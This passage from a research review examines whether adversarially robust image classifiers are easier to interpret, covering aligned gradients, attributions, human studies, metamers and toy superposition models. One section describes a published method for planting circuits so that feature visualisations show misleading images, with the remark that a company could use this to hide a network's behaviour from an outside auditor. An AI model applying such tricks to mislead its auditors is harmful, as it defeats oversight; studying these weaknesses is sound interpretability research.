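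They also trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three robust training methods, each at a range of strengths. To score alignment, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more probable. Similar results from all three methods led them to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
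|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Most aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less aligned |

More robustness therefore improves the gradients only up to a point. Past that peak, robustness and interpretability conflict, because the network stops responding to the differences between classes and its gradients become less meaningful as its accuracy falls. However, the location of the peak depends on the score, and because nobody has an ideal classifier, the diffusion model is only a stand-in for its gradients.

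### How much robustness is needed

A model needs rather little robustness to have perceptually aligned gradients, according to Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*. They trained five copies of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, one normally and four against attacks of different sizes, and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Largest change in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
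|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

All four adversarially trained networks had gradients that aligned with the image, and large attacks on them turned images of cats into dogs and images of frogs into deer. The network trained at 1/255 is the most informative because it has the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy as the standard one, so its better gradients cannot be a side effect of lower accuracy. But it classifies only 4.53% of images correctly under the usual 8/255 attack, so aligned gradients don't show that a network can withstand serious attacks.

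Srinivas and colleagues describe "weakly robust" networks as having noisy gradients, which seems to contradict this, but they probably define the term differently. Their weakly robust networks are still sensitive to off-manifold noise, whereas the network trained at 1/255 already has 34% accuracy under a 4/255 attack, so it may belong in their middle regime.

Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye and also measured how well networks located birds in images. They trained ResNet-50s to name bird species, drew a box around the region each network highlighted, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. The standard network located 60.4% of the birds and had a classification accuracy of 81.1%. Adversarial training at three increasing strengths raised localisation to 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%, but lowered classification accuracy to 78.7%, 75.9% and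 70.0%. Of the three strengths, the weakest gave the best localisation and the smallest drop in accuracy.

Some evidence comes from segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel rather than to the whole image. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) used the gradients of adversarially trained segmentation networks to fill in missing parts of images plausibly. However, limited computing power cut the training short. The best of these networks scored 32.2% on the overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary one, so the comparison is weak.

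### Training for aligned gradients directly

If aligned gradients and robustness go together, training a network to have aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any attacked images. They added a second term to the usual loss:

L(x, y) + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))].

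Here f_c is the network's score for class c, g(x, c) is a target direction that should make image x look more like class c, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the target direction.

They obtained the best targets from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the direction that most increases the probability of class c is

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x),

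and a diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right. They also tried much cruder targets, such as the direction from x towards a single arbitrary training image of class c. The results below are for CIFAR-10. They used AutoAttack with two limits: a total length of 0.5, or a change of 8/255 per pixel.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Length limit | Per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
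| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, one target image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (length limit) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training (length limit) | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

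Training for alignment made the ResNet-18 about as robust as adversarial training did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as adversarial training did. In the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the new term also improved clean accuracy. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the term acts as a useful constraint on a flexible network with little training data. Increasing λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. Adding the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 43.54% to 45.78%.

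Ganz and colleagues conclude that the connection runs in both directions, but their results with crude targets suggest another explanation. A target that points towards one arbitrary picture accounts for most of the gain against the length-limited attack, though moving in that direction just fades one photograph into another, which few people would call a meaningful edit. This target changes slowly and predictably from one image to the next, so a network that matches it will have smooth gradients, and smoothness alone makes attacks harder. The experiment therefore shows that controlling gradients can produce robustness, but not that the robustness comes from the gradients being meaningful to people.

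### Measuring attributions

Some of the work on attributions replaces visual judgement with geometry. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) starts from a linear classifier with score w·x. Its gradient is w for every image, and an image's distance from the decision boundary, where the answer changes, is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(w, x)|.

For an image of length 10, a cosine of 0.05 between the gradient and the image puts the boundary at a distance of 0.5, and a cosine of 0.3 puts it at a distance of 3. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image. In networks trained on handwritten digits and ImageNet, this relation held well on average but was much weaker for individual images, especially on ImageNet. The relation depends on how close the network is to linear around the image. Resemblance to the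 whole image is an imperfect measure of interpretability, since a gradient could resemble the image by copying its background.

Adversarial training can also make attributions sparser, so that fewer pixels matter. If an attacker can change every pixel by ε, the score of a linear classifier can fall by up to ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore in effect penalizes the absolute size of every weight, and weights that help too little drop to zero. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in a linear classifier that distinguished 5s from 7s, and Chalasani and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial training makes attributions sparser in deep networks too. A sparse attribution is quicker to read, but the pixels it leaves out may still contain useful information about the class.

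Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain why a standard network's gradient can mislead. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular to the decision boundary, which is the shortest direction to a different answer. A ReLU network applies one linear rule in each small region of the input space, and the gradient describes the rule in the image's own region. The nearest boundary may lie in another region with a different rule. In that case, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to the image but does not show what would change the answer.

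If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at the image differs from the normal of the nearest boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. Robust networks tend to have smoother gradients, so this difference should be smaller for them. On ImageNet, the difference averaged 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for a network trained against changes of length 3. It averaged 2.25 and 1.61 for networks trained against per-pixel changes of 4/255 and 8/255, respectively.

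This suggests that attributions could be improved without robust training, by computing the gradient at the nearest adversarial example or by combining the gradients along the path from there to the image. Wang and colleagues report that combining gradients gives sharper pictures, more concentrated on the object, even for standard networks. Some of the noise in the early pictures therefore came from the explanation method and not from the features the network had learned. This weakens the claim that only robust training gives readable attributions, although a picture concentrated on a dog still does not show which pattern on the dog the network uses. A plain gradient's closeness to the boundary's normal is only modestly related to how well it locates the object, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.46 on four measures.

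### Pictures that look right but mislead

Two networks can have the same gradients but compute their outputs differently. One might compute 2x directly, while the other computes 3x on one path and subtracts x on another. Both have a gradient of 2 everywhere, but their neurons and circuits differ, and removing a component affects them differently. Aligned gradients are therefore no evidence that a network's circuits are easier to follow.

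Images that maximise a unit's activation provide information about the inside of a network, but they can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. The circuit detects whether an input is a photograph or one of the artificial images that arise during the search for a maximising image. It passes on the activation of the original unit, such as one for feathers, if the input is a photograph, and that of an unrelated unit, such as one for donuts, if it is artificial. Someone who visualises the feather unit therefore sees a donut. With such circuits on every unit in the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

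A different method, used for ResNet-50, added components that are inactive on photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that the search produces. All 512 units in a layer then gave nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor.

Networks that nobody has tampered with have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how photographs of a class and a generated image for that class activate each layer of Inception-V1. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the final third. The generated images therefore reached the right output largely by activating different units than the photographs did.

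They also proved that knowing the images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation is generally not enough to predict its activation on other images, because many functions share the same extremes. But if the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, the extremes can at least show whether the unit's activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Since slow change also makes a network more robust, robust networks might have more reliable visualisations.

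Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the manipulation on a ResNet-50 trained against changes of 4/255. The detector they had built for Inception-V1 still separated photographs from generated images with 99.2% accuracy, which is enough for the deceptive circuit to work. They had to adjust the method with silent components because some photographs now activated units more strongly than the generated images did. After that, the generated images for a whole layer were again nearly identical, and the network's accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

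Adversarial training therefore does not protect visualisations against deliberate manipulation. The pictures Engstrom and colleagues made from untampered networks may still be accurate. The overlap in activations suggests that generated images are closer to normal operation in a robust network than in a standard one. A layer-by-layer comparison would test this better, but Geirhos and colleagues made one only on Inception-V1.

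## Tests of whether people understand robust models better

Much of the evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret consists of pictures that researchers judged by eye. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They cite a 2018 test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. Many methods for making these maps produced nearly the same map after the testers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In another experiment, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos therefore call for controlled experiments with people.

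### Predicting what activates a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran such an experiment on nine vision models, including a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and one without. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

Each question was about one unit. Participants saw 18 reference images, nine that activate the unit most and nine that activate it least. The references were ImageNet photographs in the natural condition and images generated by following the unit's gradient in the synthetic condition. In both conditions, participants then picked which of two new photographs activates the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

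For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and showed each unit to 30 people. They discarded responses from people who failed obvious questions or answered too quickly, which left 76,000 of 133,310. They also tuned the image generator separately for each unit, because settings designed for one architecture would have put the others at a disadvantage.

When shown generated reference images, people did significantly and substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. They also did better on the robust network than on every other model in this condition except GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1). This condition left out the two vision transformers because there is no generally accepted way to generate such images for them.

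People scored about 80% on all nine models when the references were photographs. Photographs helped far more than generated images for every model tested with both, including the robust one. The paper plots the scores with photographs for the robust and ordinary ResNet-50 but doesn't state the difference between them. It describes the differences between models with photographs as mostly non-significant, and none reached 10 percentage points, the threshold the researchers had chosen for practical relevance.

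The test would often miss a real difference between two models as small as three or four points. In a pilot, scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units, the standard error of a model's average is then 15/√84 ≈ 1.6 points, and that of the difference between two models is about 2.3 points. The researchers also corrected for comparing all 36 pairs of the nine models, which makes small differences harder to detect.

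Even so, the two conditions together show that adversarial training improved generated images as a tool for reading units, which is a weaker result than making the units themselves easier to understand. Both conditions used units from the same networks and the same kind of test photographs, and only the reference images differed. If the robust network's units had been much easier to understand, people should have done much better on them with reference photographs too, but the clear gain was limited to generated images. Better generated images could still be useful to someone who has a network's weights but no suitable photographs.

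Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with comparing these scores across models. They repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the nine most activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because they could still use the nine least activating references to rule out one of the two answers.

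The ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the original experiment, 83% to 80%, but the transformer was further above its baseline, by 27 points to 23. Colin and colleagues did not measure this baseline for the robust ResNet-50. It may differ from the ordinary network's, so the two networks' similar scores with photographs are weak evidence that their units are equally interpretable.

### Less extreme activations

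The main experiment used the easiest test images, those with the most extreme activations in the dataset. To make the task harder, Zimmermann and colleagues took test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, and from the matching low percentiles, but kept the same references. When the references were photographs, scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. When the references were generated images, a small increase in difficulty brought scores close to chance.

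The activations of the units the researchers checked formed a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This suggests that the units don't respond to one thing at their extremes and another at more ordinary activations, which would have made the references irrelevant to the harder questions. Units that people understood well in the easy task were not reliably easy in the harder one. People had therefore learned something about what activates a unit most, but rather little about how it behaves on most images.

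The researchers ran the harder versions only on the ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained with image captions, so we don't know whether people's understanding declines less for robust units than for ordinary ones at moderate activations. This is worth testing because Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical result implies that extreme images are more informative when a unit's activation changes slowly with the image.

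The experiment also assumes that each feature has its own neuron. If a robust network had cleaner feature directions that did not line up with its neurons, this test could miss the improvement.

### Automated scores and feature directions

Testing people is expensive, which is one reason why so few robust networks have human scores. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let E₊ and E₋ be the most and least activating references, q₊ and q₋ the corresponding test images, and s the average similarity between a test image and a set of references. The program computes

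[s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)].

Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the most activating references and 0.3 to the least activating ones, while q₋ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The result is (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.4. A larger value means a higher estimated probability of answering correctly, and the average probability over 20 questions is the unit's machine interpretability score.

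These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human scores across models and 0.80 across single units. The researchers also used the program to choose the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest in two networks, then tested those units on people, and the results matched the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the variation came from a minority of units that were close to uninterpretable. The 835 models include the robust ResNet-50, but the paper does not report how it compares with the ordinary one. They also include an ordinary Inception-v3 and one labelled adversarial, so the scores for another comparison may already exist.

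Any such comparison would have to use networks of similar accuracy, because more accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training, its score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

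Colin and colleagues addressed the problem of single units by testing SAE features instead. They showed people where a feature was active in several photographs, then asked them either to click where it would be active in a new photograph or to describe it in words. Neither task showed answer options, so people could not succeed by ruling out a wrong one. Across 13,400 responses on six vision transformers, a model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were. Features that were active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to understand.

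People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model that came last on the clicking task and on how well people's descriptions agreed. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that people understand a robust network's features because pictures of them look clear. However, none of the six models was described as adversarially trained, and no human or automated study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have reported interpretability scores for matched robust and standard vision networks.

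### Images that a network treats as the same

Another group of experiments tests whether people and networks ignore the same differences between images. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they changed random noise until it produced almost the same activations as a photograph, but they did this at several stages of each network. Whichever stage they matched, all later stages responded almost identically to both images, and the network assigned them to the same class.

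Feather and colleagues asked about 20 people per experiment to assign each image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For ten standard vision models, people recognised metamers from early stages but were near chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise.

This is a problem for interpretation because people often name a representation after the photographs that produce it. If static produces the same activations as a photograph of a dog, "dog" does not fully describe what those activations represent.

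Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognisable in all five robust vision models in the first comparison, which covered two architectures. Control networks trained on random changes of the same size did not show the same benefit. Adding a smoothness constraint to the search made the metamers of a standard AlexNet more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did, so smoothness does not fully explain the gain. Even in the robust networks, metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than photographs.

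Adversarial training also helped in most tests on networks that recognise spoken words, especially when the attacks altered a representation modelled on the inner ear rather than the sound wave.

However, greater robustness did not reliably mean more recognisable metamers. The table gives the correlations for metamers from the final stage of vision models.

| Type of robustness | Models compared | Correlation with recognisability |
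|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26, standard and robust | 0.73 |
| Adversarial | 25, all adversarially trained | 0.31, not significant |
| Corruption (ImageNet-C) | 26, standard and robust | −0.16, not significant |

The first correlation mostly reflects the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. The second result covers only 25 models, so it does not rule out a moderate relationship. However, a comparison of two modified AlexNets also suggests that robustness alone is not enough to make metamers recognisable. One network blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. The two were about equally robust to attack, but the first had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that the benefit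 comes from something about adversarial training, not from robustness itself.

They also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which usually failed to recognise metamers from standard networks but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of the peculiarities of individual networks. In line with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that searching for images that match several networks at once can produce recognisable late-stage metamers.

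The results depend partly on how researchers search for the images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) attributes conflicting findings in earlier work mainly to the loss used in the search. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients. For the late layers of standard networks, it found images that other networks recognised far more often than they recognised ordinary metamers. Unrecognisable metamers show that a network responds to some noise as it does to a photograph, but they don't show that noise makes up most of the images that produce the same response.

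Recognisable metamers do not make a network interpretable either. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that passes its input through unchanged would do perfectly on their test. Its metamers would look like the original photographs, even though the model had computed nothing to interpret.

### Agreement about what an image shows

People and robust networks can also disagree about which object an image shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that two robust classifiers confidently labelled differently. They made the images with an image generator so that people could recognise something in them. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels.

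Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People had to choose between two classifiers' answers, so whenever one classifier agreed with a person, the other did not. The four agreement rates therefore had to average 50%, and rates this close to 50% show only that no classifier was consistently closer to people than the rest.

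Seventeen other robust models provide a fairer test, since the researchers had not used them to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. But the images were still chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, and the experiment included no standard ones. It shows that robust networks do not classify images as people do, but not whether they come closer than standard networks. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that made this comparison on simpler images. When a robust and a standard network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

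## Small networks whose features are known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained image network, so when an adversarially trained network seems easier to interpret, researchers cannot check directly whether its features overlap less or whether it has fewer of them. They can check both in a small network trained on artificial data, because they choose the features in advance.

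### A narrow layer and a ReLU

Most of this work uses a toy model from Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability S, which is called the sparsity. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a layer with only m dimensions and then tries to rebuild the original list:

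h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i in the narrow layer. The second step projects onto the same directions, and the bias b can subtract small false signals. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance I_i.

Without the ReLU, the network has no reason to store more than m features. Elhage and colleagues show that its loss then behaves like

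Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap more. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is present.

The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two equally important features share a single dimension, and each is present with probability p. The network can store one feature and always output the average value of the other, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can represent the two features in opposite directions, +1 and −1, which causes errors only when both are present and gives an expected loss of p²/3. Storing one feature is better when both are always present (a loss of 0.083 against 0.333), but sharing the dimension is better when each is present 10% of the time (0.003 against 0.031). The losses are equal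 at p = 4/7, or about 57%.

Larger toy networks behave similarly. When features are common, the network stores the m most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. As features become rarer, it first packs some of them into opposite pairs, then into more crowded arrangements such as pentagons. The changes between arrangements are often abrupt.

A represented feature has a direction of length about 1, and an ignored feature has one of length near 0. The sum of the squared lengths is thus roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the number of dimensions, m, gives the features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition. When two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, each gets half of it. Scherlis and colleagues call this fraction the feature's capacity.

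If we rotate all the feature directions together, every neuron in this narrow layer changes but the network's output stays the same. The model can therefore show whether features overlap, but not whether single neurons have one meaning. Elhage and colleagues also built a version with a ReLU inside the narrow layer. In that version, many neurons each represented one feature when features were common and several when features were rare. All the attacks on toy models described below used narrow layers without that ReLU.

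### Superposition and vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks by changing each input by 10% of the average input length. Gradient-based attacks often failed when features were very rare, because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient. The team therefore calculated the best attack on each output directly from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

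Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removed it completely only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length. Training against the weaker attacks ordinarily used may therefore leave a good deal of superposition in place.

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments using 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different sparsities, with features present anywhere from always to 10% of the time. Their main attack added a little noise to get around the zero gradients, then took one gradient step 10% as long as the average input. They divided each network's vulnerability by that of the network whose features were always present, which had no superposition.

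Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features sat in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. It may occur because, without a bias, only one of the two outputs in a pair can be above zero at a time, so an attacker cannot switch on the false feature without first cancelling the true one. The dip may also depend on the attack, since the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 when Gorton and Lewis used the attack that Elhage and colleagues had calculated from the weights.

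Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the superposition, so the data could be causing the trend. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data would have the opposite effect, because rarer features leave more outputs at zero and give an attacker less to exploit. In their second experiment, which avoids much of this problem, they trained new networks at the same sparsities on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, then compared them with the standard networks.

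At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one closely examined pair, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. An attack on the standard network activated many interfering features at once, whereas the robust network responded similarly to clean and attacked inputs.

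The robust networks also withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. If adversarial training worked only by reducing superposition, a robust and a standard network with the same number of features per dimension should be equally vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis suspect some patterns of overlap are safer than others. A more negative bias could also help, since it suppresses false signals without changing any feature's direction. Some of the robustness may therefore come without any loss of features.

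### Predicting attacks from feature directions

If attackers exploit overlap between feature directions, knowing those directions should be enough to predict the attack. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with their small linear classifier, which passes the evidence for each class through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The correct answer is always the class with the most evidence, so they could check that a successful attack changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

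Their formula for the best attack depends on how much each class's direction overlaps with the target's direction minus the source's. Take three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with this push is zero, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. The best attacks on these two networks differ even though both networks store the same number of classes in the same number of dimensions.

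The attacks PGD found were close to the predicted ones. The cosine between the predicted and actual changes was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, it was about zero.

The geometry also explains why an attack on one network sometimes works on another. Rotating all the directions in a network together doesn't change the best attack, so two networks with the same arrangement are vulnerable to the same attacks. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

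Stevinson and colleagues varied the amount of superposition by changing the number of classes per dimension. The table shows the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attacks of length up to 0.2.

| Width of the narrow layer | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

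In a separate test with one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table's figures for that setup are still below 100%, presumably because they include ordinary errors and attacks that changed the correct answer.

An independent replication in 2026 confirmed the main trends. Attacks matched the predictions even more closely, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose, and attacks transferred better between networks with similar arrangements. Some numbers differed. With two classes per dimension in the five-dimensional layer, a stronger version of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 70.5%. The replication also found no consistent advantage for the wider layer at a given number of classes per dimension.

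Stevinson and colleagues then placed a similar narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how much the changed pixels shifted each class's score and compared these shifts with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. They left out the source and target classes, which would have matched automatically. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlap.

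The effect also appears in networks without a bottleneck. In these networks, stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

But these correlations concern the form of an attack, and overlap in the last layer does not seem to determine whether an attack succeeds. When the narrow layer was widened from two to ten dimensions, the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, so the wider networks were slightly less robust relative to their clean accuracy.

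Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that too little capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability, since accuracy on noisy and blurred images did improve with the wider layer. The result also suggests that removing overlap between classes at the end of an image network does little to protect it. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, as could the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in image data. In the toy classifier, by contrast, errors can arise only in the narrow layer.

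### Which features a robust network gives up

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to study why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the layer. This explanation combines the two theories of adversarial examples.

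When all features were equally strong, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at each of four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90. Elimadi then strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6.0 and weakened 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities. The standard network dropped none at the two highest sparsities, 0.88 and 0.90.

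If each represented feature has a length of about 1, the standard network has 100/20 = 5 features per dimension and the robust one has 30/20 = 1.5. By Shi and colleagues' bound, a feature's squared overlaps with the other features must then add up to at least 4 on average in the standard network and 0.5 in the robust one. The robust network still has superposition, but much less of it.

The size of the attack helps explain why the dropped features are exactly the weak ones. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three strong features are present at a time, each with a value between 5.4 and 6. An input therefore has a length of about 10, and a 10% attack has a length of about 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change it by about five times its largest possible value. Hardly any information about the feature remains after such an attack, whatever the network does.

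Dropping the weak features also adds little to the loss. The loss squares each error, so an error of the same proportion adds (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much to the loss on a strong feature as on a weak one. Together, the 70 weak features make up only about 0.26% of the average squared length of an input. Elimadi's experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that are both easy to overwrite and nearly irrelevant to the loss, but we can't determine from it which of these two properties matters more.

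Elimadi's weak features differ from the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which help a classifier find the right label, so losing them lowers accuracy. Elimadi's network is trained without labels to reproduce its input, so a weak feature helps only to reconstruct itself. Testing whether adversarial training drops features that help predict a label would require a toy network that classifies its inputs. Elimadi acknowledges that the weak features only approximate the original idea of non-robust features.

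Another limitation is the range of sparsities tested. Elimadi chose a range because adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features than standard ones within it. At sparsities of 0.7 or below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 0.98 or above both kept them all. Gorton and Lewis tested sparsities only up to 0.9. Real features may be much rarer. Elhage and colleagues expect that some features in language models, such as a reference to a little-known person, occur less than once in a million tokens. The toy results do not show that adversarial training would remove such features.

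Elimadi measures superposition as the total squared length of the feature directions divided by the number of dimensions. In a layer of fixed width, this measure falls whenever the network drops a feature. The experiment shows which features disappear, but the link between fewer features and less superposition follows mostly from this definition.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept, and suggests that this is a second reason for dropping them. A feature counts as dropped when its vector is shorter than 0.01, and Elimadi rescaled the vectors before measuring their overlap. The direction of such a short vector may mean very little, which makes this result harder to interpret.

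Even with these limitations, the experiment shows how a robust network could be easier to interpret because it represents fewer features. Someone studying the robust network has only 30 directions to identify, with less overlap between them, and can understand everything the layer represents. But the layer no longer represents the other 70 of the 100 features. Losing them adds very little squared error, but if any of these faint features mattered for a task, neither the network nor the person studying it could recover them from that layer.

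A fair comparison would therefore need a standard network that represents as few features as the robust one. This is possible in toy models, where Elhage and colleagues found that a simple penalty on the narrow layer's activations removes superposition without adversarial training, though it raises the loss. If the two networks were equally easy to read, the smaller number of features would account for the improvement in interpretability. If the robust network were still easier to read, adversarial training would have to be improving how the remaining features are arranged.

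## Counting features in trained image networks

These comparisons are harder to repeat on a trained image network. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers can apply the definition of superposition to a trained network only after proposing which properties of the input the network represents and estimating their directions.

Counting the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary can undercount its features, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues explain in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. The activations of N neurons can vary in at most N independent directions, so the count can never exceed N, however many features share the layer. For example, three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a layer of two neurons would count as two.

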